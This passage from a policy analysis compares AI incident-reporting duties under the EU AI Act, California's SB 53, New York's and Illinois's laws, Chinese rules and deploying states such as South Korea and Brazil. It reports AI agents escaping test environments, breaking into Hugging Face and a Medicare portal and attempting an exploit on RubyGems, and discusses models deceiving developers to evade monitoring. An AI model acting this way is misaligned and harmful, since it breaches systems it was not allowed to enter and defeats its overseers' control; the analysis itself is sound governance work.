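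OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, not as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* is somewhat sympathetic to that choice, since a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. The attempts to exploit the site come closest, but the Code's category is for serious breaches, and a failed attempt is a near miss. The number of agents and edits involved makes the episode even harder to classify. Fernández Ashman and colleagues had warned that the draft guidance for high-risk systems assumed one system failing on one occasion. On DseWiki, agents made fewer than five edits each on average, and probably no single edit did measurable harm.

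Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. In ABC Color, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to news of the incident by confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which the Commission already had. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it came later and covers each incident separately, but neither outlet has the documents, so the question remains open.

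The RubyGems case is clearer. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The researchers said the agents had also tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the case but had received no formal report. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If the agents did nothing more, OpenAI had nothing to report.

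Euractiv infers from this record that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. It probably does, but the definition lends itself to a narrow reading, and the company applies it before any regulator sees the facts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff triage a possible incident, investigate it, and then analyse whether any law requires a report. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would leave much less to the company's judgement.

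### Internal tests and the part played by luck

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market. The New York Times concluded that this exemption made enforcement unclear for the Hugging Face breach, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

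The particular facts of this case strengthened the argument for a legal duty to report. One of the two models had already been released, so OpenAI could not easily describe the whole episode as work on an unlaunched product. The agents also got into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face noticed and went public. If neither model had been released, the argument would be much weaker, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion.

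By October the AI Office was looking into both companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. Lawyers dispute this, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it could get round the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The breach would then lie in how the company prepared the test.

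There are also textual arguments for requiring developers to report break-ins that began as experiments. Act legal reads the Code's reporting commitments as covering a model's entire life cycle, and OpenAI's framework extends in some cases to models that the company deploys only internally. Article 2(8) also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but this helps little because the Act defines the phrase as the planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an agent breaking into another company's server. It is hard to believe that legislators meant to exempt such break-ins, but the wording leaves a developer's lawyers ample room to argue that they are exempt, and no court has ruled on the question.

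An intrusion like Australia's would probably fall outside the Act, because Australia's involved no released model and is not known to have led to any of the four harms. Its location outside the EU is a smaller obstacle. The definition does not require the harm to occur in the EU, although the fundamental-rights category concerns obligations under EU law.

The Code's five-day category fits better, though whether the breach was "serious" is debatable. If it was, OpenAI should have reported it by 17 August at the latest, because its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. That deadline fell more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the European Commission, and Australia would have learned of it only if the Commission had decided to disclose it.

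### Enforcement since August 2026

All three incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied for a year. According to a legal briefing from Mondaq, the Commission can first send a developer a binding request for information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines under Article 101 run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

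The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation of their models and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Questions about the escaped agents followed in October, according to Bloomberg, and the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round on 6 November.

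That round shows how little the Commission had learned from the reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The duty was then fifteen months old. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had seen incident reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

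Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies may begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can check the reports it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At about the same time, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office and a tool that lets employees of AI companies report violations in confidence. The tool may do more than the extra staff to uncover unreported incidents, since insiders know what to look for. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding obligations still rely on the companies' own declarations. GovAI points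 out that the EU also does not require an outside investigation after an incident.

Politics may also restrain the Commission. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face severe consequences. Fining OpenAI for a late report would risk American retaliation over an offence that most voters have never heard of. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has already said that enforcement is weaker than he would like.

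### Where a report goes next

Even inside the EU, a report may reach few governments. The developer sends it to national authorities only "as appropriate", and Article 55 does not require the AI Office to circulate it to the 27 member states. Their representatives meet the Commission on the AI Board, which received a briefing on technological developments on 18 November. Two days earlier, the Office had given a similar briefing, which covered incidents among other topics, to an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society. A government can get a general picture from such meetings, but it is unlikely to get a warning that would lead it to switch off a system.

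Under Article 78, the Commission and national authorities must protect any trade secrets, source code and information bearing on public or national security that they hold. The same article preserves their right to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, so confidentiality is a poor reason not to inform a victim.

For states outside the EU, the important provision is Article 78(5), which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with another country's regulators where this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement with that country is in place. Nothing in the Act obliges the EU to tell a non-EU government about an incident, even one on that government's own territory. A state that wants to benefit therefore has to negotiate an arrangement in advance. It also needs a regulator to receive the material, and Australia, for example,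 is still planning its AI regulator. A warning with no confidential content would presumably need no arrangement, but an EU official would still have to decide to send it.

The Commission has fewer reasons than a host government to withhold information, because it has no national lead in frontier models to protect. It does need companies to keep reporting candidly, but a brief notice to the affected government would do little to discourage that. The draft guidance on Article 73 is also meant to align EU reporting, where possible, with the common framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Compatible formats would make sharing easier but would not give the Commission a reason to share.

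### Influence outside the EU

EU law can help people outside the EU even if the EU shares no reports with other countries, provided the law changes how developers behave everywhere. This can happen through the "Brussels effect", in which a company follows EU rules worldwide because doing so costs less than running a separate version for Europe.

Safeguards trained into a model are likely to be kept outside Europe too. A developer that wanted weaker ones elsewhere would have to train or adapt a second version, test it and maintain it, and most of its customers would get a less safe product. Monitoring of agents during tests is even more likely to extend beyond Europe. Nobody knows in advance whose server an escaped agent will enter, so a company that wants to meet the five-day deadline for European incidents has to monitor all its agents. An Australian or Kenyan ministry benefits from that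 monitoring even if its country has no AI law.

A company can, however, write a report for the EU and send it to nobody else. Notification may therefore be among the Act's requirements for developers that are least likely to spread beyond the EU on their own.

Christoph is more hopeful about the EU's requirements for evaluation, documentation and incident reporting. He argues that if they become standard and affordable enough, companies will use one package for many regulators because it saves them work. He thinks this applies most directly to countries that import AI, since those hoping to build their own industry may prefer a domestic system even if it costs more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape what the world expects of frontier developers.

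OpenAI's framework lends this some support, since the same document serves as its safety framework under Californian law and as the public summary that the EU's Code requires. But a published framework describes a company's general practice, and the company loses nothing by letting another government read it, whereas an incident report is confidential and usually embarrassing. Even a company that has already written one has little reason to send it to a government that cannot demand it.

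The evidence on safeguards is thin too. OpenAI has a separate Preparedness Framework for severe risks, which includes practices it says go beyond current legal requirements, so some of its precautions might well exist without the AI Act. Embarrassment over Hugging Face explains OpenAI's search for other escapes at least as well as European law does. A developer that finds the rules too burdensome can also delay a model's European release, leaving the rest of the world with the unmodified version.

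The EU is also trying to extend its influence by agreement. Virkkunen says it is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. Without waiting for those rules, a deploying state could require any developer that files a report with the AI Office about an incident on that state's territory to send it a copy at the same time. This would take the developer almost no extra work, and refusing would be awkward to explain. The requirement would cover only incidents that companies accept they must report to the AI Office, and the Medicare intrusion might not have been one of them.

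## Reporting laws in host jurisdictions: California, New York, Illinois and China

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate frontier models where they are made. Its reporting law has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law but set shorter deadlines, and their versions take effect at the start of 2027. China's deadlines are a few hours, but its regulators wrote them mainly for cyber incidents. None of these laws requires an authority to inform a foreign government. A developer whose agent broke into a system like Australia's would probably not have to report the break-in under any of them.

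### One definition in three American laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires reports from anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, in the final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold, as does Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws also cover foreign developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

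All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

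A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Sidhu and colleagues note that a clause such as the one on deception determines whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

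The main differences between the laws concern deadlines, offices and fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe it |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
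| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| First anonymised annual report due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The Illinois penalties come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

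In negotiations over New York's law, Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's 15-day reporting deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They were less successful on fines, which the original bill had set at up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

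The fines are small relative to revenue. They apply only to "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent. Frontier developers with lower revenue must report too, but face no penalty under these laws if they don't. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fines do, though all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a missed report.

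### The Medicare intrusion under each law

The intrusion into the Medicare portal was not a critical safety incident under California law unless OpenAI's logs contain evidence that the agent hid its actions from the company. The intrusion killed or hurt nobody, no one has reported a theft of weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deception, covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas the published accounts describe an agent that got past an Australian agency's defences. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would have been the same there if their laws had been in force. California officials have taken a similar view of the Hugging Face break-in.

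Either deadline would have been short enough. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before the company's email of 10 September. New York's legislators fought hard over the number of days, but in a case like this one the definition of a reportable incident matters far more.

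The American laws suit the case better than the EU's in one respect, because they apply to a model from the start of training, whether or not the company has released it. The reporting form also includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI could not have escaped these laws by pointing out that the agent was experimental. Large developers must also send the host authority a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are due even if no one has been harmed, so they could alert officials to a dangerous model before its first serious incident.

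Harm abroad counts, because none of the three definitions restricts where the victims must be. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but that limit does not apply to the victims. If a frontier model contributed to 60 deaths in a cyberattack on Kenyan hospitals, the developer would have to report it to California authorities. However, a risk arising from "lawful activity of the federal government" is not a catastrophic risk, an exception that matters more to foreigners than to Californians. An American military or intelligence operation that used a model lawfully under American law and did great damage in another country might therefore produce no report.

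### Near misses and small related incidents

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared which incidents SB 53 and the EU's AI Act would catch. Using ten test cases, they found two weaknesses in both laws and a third only in the AI Act, which uses legal terms that nobody can test under time pressure. "Infringement of fundamental rights" is hard to measure on the day of an incident, whereas SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion can at least be counted. But those thresholds are easy to apply partly because they are so high that very few events will come near them.

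The first weakness both laws share is that they mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and the developer often cannot see that harm. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses. California's deception clause is a partial exception because it does not require an injury.

The gap in SB 53 is slightly wider than they suggest. They cite the definition in the law's whistleblower protections, which counts a theft of model weights if it leads to property damage. The definition that governs reporting does not include property damage, so a theft that leads only to financial loss is not reportable unless the loss is large enough to be catastrophic.

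Gomez and colleagues propose that three events should trigger an immediate alert, even without proof of harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would greatly help people misuse it, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. The third trigger might well have covered the Medicare intrusion, depending on how strictly one reads "control". OpenAI had not authorised the agent to enter a government system without permission, but it could presumably have shut the agent down at any time.

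The second shared weakness is that the laws treat each incident separately. In one of the ten test cases, thousands of unconnected users had xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Because each image was a separate act, only the total showed the scale of the problem. SB 53 requires catastrophic damage to arise from "a single incident", so if a model carried out 100 unrelated frauds of $20 million each, the developer might have nothing to report despite $2 billion in losses.

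Gomez and colleagues would group small incidents that fall within a set period and share a cause, such as the same underlying model, similar behaviour in several models, or a common adversary. This is sensible, but an authority can group only the incidents it hears about, and neither law requires companies to report small ones individually. Patterns that involve several developers are even harder to detect, because no company can see its competitors' logs. A host authority is best placed to combine those logs. California's law lets members of the public file reports, which may help a little, though they can rarely tell which model was involved.

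### Who may receive a report

In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Illinois has the same list of recipients, which includes no foreign governments and no catch-all category. Before sharing a report, officials in both states must "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Australia could still learn of an incident from the US federal government, but the state would have to decide to inform the federal government, which would then have to decide to inform Australia. No law requires either government to consider Australia's interests.

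New York's law allows broader sharing than California's. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering continuing risks and the need to coordinate. The New York State Senate's text does not require these entities to be American. It also lets the office share the regular summaries of risk from internal use, which California's list does not mention. Officials may consider trade secrets and security but do not have to. On a plain reading, the office could forward a report to Services Australia on the day it arrives.

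The New York office has no obligation to share information with foreign governments, and it may hesitate. A state's dealings with foreign governments can raise constitutional questions, and New York's exemption from its own public-records law would not bind an Australian agency. But the office belongs to a financial regulator, and such regulators routinely exchange confidential information with foreign counterparts. The Act also authorises the office to consider further reporting requirements, and lists "sharing plans and protocols" among the examples. The office could plausibly use that power to ask each developer which foreign authorities it would contact after an incident, and how. This is the most promising opening in American law for deploying states because it needs no new statute.

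All three laws may also require developers to alert foreign authorities in an emergency. When a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or safety agency "with jurisdiction". If the people in danger are in Sydney, that agency is surely Australian. But the laws don't say that a foreign authority qualifies, and a cautious lawyer could read their phrase "as required by law" as referring to American law. A company that wanted to be sure of complying would notify both American and Australian authorities.

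Foreign officials can also read what developers must publish. In California, this includes a safety framework and, for large developers, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments for each new frontier model. Developers may remove anything that would harm their trade secrets or US national security. The annual incident reports will be anonymous and combined, and they will be of little use as warnings because each covers a whole year.

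SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical incidents if they report serious concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It would not protect an engineer who wrote directly to the government of an affected state, though other laws might.

### The federal position

US federal law places no general duty on developers to report AI incidents. Bills have stalled in Congress, including one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have required developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

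The White House has instead relied on a voluntary accord with the companies, and this autumn its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A company that ignored either would risk damaging its relations with the administration, which matter to firms that want federal contracts and export licences, but it would not break any reporting statute. Because the arrangement is informal, an affected state also has no binding commitment to cite, and the US government can change its expectations without telling anyone abroad.

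In December 2025 the administration issued an executive order threatening US states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws. IAPP reports that New York's was the first major state AI law to pass despite the order. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, however, that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Under the second, more surprising exception, a federal agency could use secrecy terms in a contract to override a developer's duty to tell California about an incident those terms cover. Nothing suggests that an agency has done this, but any incidents hidden this way would likely be among the more serious ones.

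The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could create a national reporting duty. The three states have prepared for this by allowing developers to follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of the state's own. California would accept reports sent only to the federal government. New York would require a copy at the same time, and Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them, or replace them with a weaker rule.

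A federal duty would have advantages for deploying states even if its terms were no better than California's, because the State Department and the intelligence agencies already have foreign partners they can reach at any hour, which California's emergency office lacks. But the federal government has treated access to frontier models as a strategic asset. Unless Congress also specified when officials must warn an affected state, reports might reach Washington faster but not be passed on.

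### China: reports within hours, limits on what may leave

The World Internet Conference lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, human-like chatbots and, since May 2026, the use of AI agents. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, but they set no deadline in hours for the report. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and development not open to that public. They therefore do not cover an unreleased model under test, and EU rules may not either.

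China's strict deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Under the national measures on cybersecurity incident reporting, in force since November 2025, network operators must report any incident above a set level of severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its supervising ministry and the police. In the most serious cases, the ministry then has another half hour to alert the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Most private companies have four hours to tell the regulator's provincial office. Operators must submit a fuller account within 30 days of the end of the incident. Those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time can expect more lenient treatment, an incentive that California's law lacks.

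These deadlines are far shorter than any in the American laws, but the duty falls on the operator of the network that suffers the incident. A Chinese AI company has to report if hackers disrupt its own systems badly enough. If its agent broke into someone else's system, the owner of that system would have to report, and only if the owner operated in China. The measures list no foreign recipient for reports. An intrusion by a Chinese company's agent into the Medicare portal would probably create no duty to report in China either, because the agency running the portal would be in Australia and the damage would be too small anyway.

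China also restricts what a company may say abroad. Rules in force since September 2021 give the maker of a digital product two days to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also bar anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered the Medicare portal through a flaw in Services Australia's own code, the company could probably tell the agency, since the agency would count as the maker. If the flaw were in software the agency had bought, the company could tell the vendor but would have to keep the details from the agency until they became public. Under the Data Security Law, the company would also need official approval before giving the Australian police any logs stored in China.

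The American state laws don't require OpenAI to warn Australia, but they allow it to. In China, a company that wants to warn a foreign victim may first have to work out whether the warning is legal, and a careful one will ask the government. This is in tension with Chinese diplomacy. The chair's statement from the high-level AI governance meeting in Shanghai in July 2026 called for early warning of risks and for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". The Chinese government can reconcile the two by passing on warnings itself, as the channel with Washington is meant to allow, but a country without such a channel depends on Beijing's goodwill.

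### The case for keeping reports at home

SB 53 keeps incident reports secret on the grounds that they may contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response if the public saw it. The same concern applies with some force to sharing reports with foreign governments, which have their own leaks, transparency laws and spies. A report on a model that deceived its developer would be especially sensitive because it would explain how the developer monitors its models and how one of them evaded the monitoring. That information is a trade secret, and it would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the evasion.

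The host state's best argument against sharing reports may be that it would make developers less candid. California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may add to this later but does not have to, so officials rely on its goodwill for anything that would help them understand the cause. If OpenAI's lawyers expected California to forward the company's reports to Australia, where the government is considering criminal penalties, they would limit each report to the legal minimum.

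Sending only a summary would meet most of the objections about security and trade secrets. A summary could have given Services Australia the information it needed about the intrusion without revealing how OpenAI trains or monitors its models, and the weakness was in Australia's own system. California's four items are already close to such a summary, so an official could prepare one in perhaps an hour. The three legislatures also require an anonymised version of incident reports every year, so they have accepted that officials can remove secrets from the reports and still provide useful information.

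When an incident has no identifiable victim, such as a model deceiving its developer inside the company's own laboratory, no foreign government has a stronger claim to the details than any other, and the host can reasonably withhold them and share only the general lesson. A duty to forward summaries could therefore be limited to incidents that affect a known system or group of people in another country. California could do this by adding the affected country's government to its list of recipients, but the change would achieve little unless the Legislature also widened the definition of an incident.

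A summary does less to encourage candour, because even two sentences can alert a foreign prosecutor to a possible crime. Only the affected state can offer protection from its own law, for example by agreeing not to use a forwarded summary as evidence against the company that filed the report. Australia plans to protect companies that report promptly, and it could extend that protection to reports that arrive through a host government.

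## What states without frontier developers have written into their own laws

A state that hosts no frontier developer can still pass a law requiring foreign companies to report incidents to it. The EU has done so, and Australia plans to. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions and found that no other had done so by the end of July 2026. Many of these governments have written rules on general-purpose AI, but these mostly bind local banks, courts, platforms and agencies, which rarely know why a model failed.

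### Twenty jurisdictions and 382 provisions

The sample consists of the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The researchers wanted a spread of regions and languages they could work in. They then scored each jurisdiction on factors such as economic weight and diplomacy to check that the sample covered a wide range. Because the sample isn't random, the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions, not deploying states in general.

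Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched for official texts in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each relevant section of a text as one provision and noted who bears the duty, its legal form and the penalty for ignoring it. They recorded a "confirmed absence" if a full search of an area found nothing and an outside expert who reviewed the results knew of no missing text. They can therefore report that a country lacks a duty, which a missing entry in most trackers does not establish. An AI model proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked every entry against the original text. The team used machine translation with extra checks for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

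Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while about half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Incident reporting is the subject of 27 provisions. Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose models: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE. France and Germany have one only through EU law.

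Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty works only if it specifies a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 provisions in their sample, three state both a deadline and a consequence, two of them in EU law and one in a Brazilian rule for courts. Nineteen state no consequence, though in India this is partly deliberate. India's guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalty, in the hope that companies will be candid.

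The 22 per cent figure probably understates how many rules companies follow. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. This pressure works on firms that could lose a licence or a relationship with a ministry, and many foreign developers have neither.

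The study also counts a reporting duty only if it is triggered by harm that has already happened, so it would miss a rule limited to near misses. Its categories come largely from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under a neutral set of categories.

### Duties that travel through older regimes

Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues found handling general-purpose AI, about four in five existed before they took on that role. Governments have mostly added AI to the work of existing financial supervisors, data protection authorities and ministries. This is quick because the regulator already has powers over the firms, and the firms already know where to send a report. However, the reporting duty then reaches only the firms the regulator already supervised.

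Outside the EU, the only binding duty in the sample for private companies to report serious incidents applies to India's online intermediaries, such as social media platforms. They must report certain unlawful material if another statute already requires someone to report the offence, and a platform that fails to act can lose its legal protection for what users post. The company that trained the model that generated the material has no such duty.

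Eight of the 27 reporting provisions use channels that governments built for financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, or online safety, and these channels have their own triggers. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious payment may trigger none of them. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have triggered a privacy channel even if OpenAI had been subject to one, since nobody has found evidence that the agent reached patient records.

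Governments can collect reports of AI misuse through existing channels. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises their suspicion. India's computer emergency team has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

The other structural problem is that every duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on its own system. If an update made a popular model misread dates, it could cause errors at a bank in Seoul, a court in São Paulo and a hospital in Singapore in the same week. The bank might tell its supervisor and the court its governing council, while the hospital might tell nobody. Each would see an isolated error. Only the developer could connect them, and none of these countries requires it to report the connection. No jurisdiction in the sample, including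 the EU, has assigned any body to combine reports across developers and deployments.

Information about risks is shared even less before an incident. Fewer than a quarter of risk assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not.

A government could partly address this alone by having one office collect the reports that its financial, health and cyber regulators already receive. The office could look for common causes behind separate incidents, as some financial rules already require firms to do. It would still have to infer the cause from the damage, because the developer's logs would be abroad.

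### Which laws reach a foreign developer

The table below uses Schwab and colleagues' coding to compare seven laws, bills and guidelines from five countries.

| Text | Status | Who bears the duties | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force | AI companies, including foreign ones | None |
| South Korea: AI guidelines for finance | Voluntary | Financial companies | "Immediately" |
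| Brazil: resolution on AI in the courts | In force | Courts | Within 72 hours |
| Brazil: general AI bill | Before the legislature since 2023 | Developers, among others | Yes, with the deadline left to regulators |
| Kenya: AI bill | In committee | Developers, among others | None |
| Nigeria: digital economy bill | In committee | Developers, among others | None |
| Japan: procurement guideline | Guidance | Public bodies and their suppliers | Yes, with no fixed deadline |

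South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, plainly reaches foreign developers. Yi (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a lawyer's guide to the Act, explains that it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. An AI company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any one of four tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
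- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year
- an earlier fine for a particular breach of the Act

The agent deals with the science ministry for the company, and the law treats the agent's violations as the company's. OpenAI and Google met the tests when the Act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

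But South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require these companies to give warnings. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), developers of "high-performance" models may have to run a risk management plan and report the results to the ministry. Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in either the Act or its enforcement decree. Korea's only incident provision is in its voluntary guidelines for finance, under which firms should tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk. The guidelines cover incidents that "may occur" as well as those that have occurred, so they come closer to near-miss reporting than most laws do. However, if an OpenAI agent broke into a Korean ministry, none of these texts would require OpenAI to tell anyone in Korea. The government was consulting in the summer on a further rule for high-performance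 models, which may close part of this gap.

Even the duty to report on risk management may apply to very few models. The decree covers a model only if its training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and it also passes tests of how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. In January the government believed that no model in the world qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, but newer models may qualify now.

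Enforcement is light too. The fine for failing to appoint a domestic agent is 20 million won, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue figure in the first test, and the government has promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions. Lee (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, reported that by August only Anthropic had notified the ministry of an agent and that officials were urging the other foreign companies to comply. A company that ignored this duty might still warn a government whose system its AI agent had entered, but a state that struggles to get developers to provide a name and address should not count on them to report incidents.

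Korean lawyers have also noticed that the Act does not fit agents well. Kim's (2026) *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* reports criticism that the Act leaves unclear who must do what and lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours and can order corrections. This is the one complete reporting duty outside the EU, and it applies only to courts. If a foreign model invented a precedent and a judge relied on it, the court would have to report the error, but the developer would not. Brazil's general AI bill would extend reporting to developers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years.

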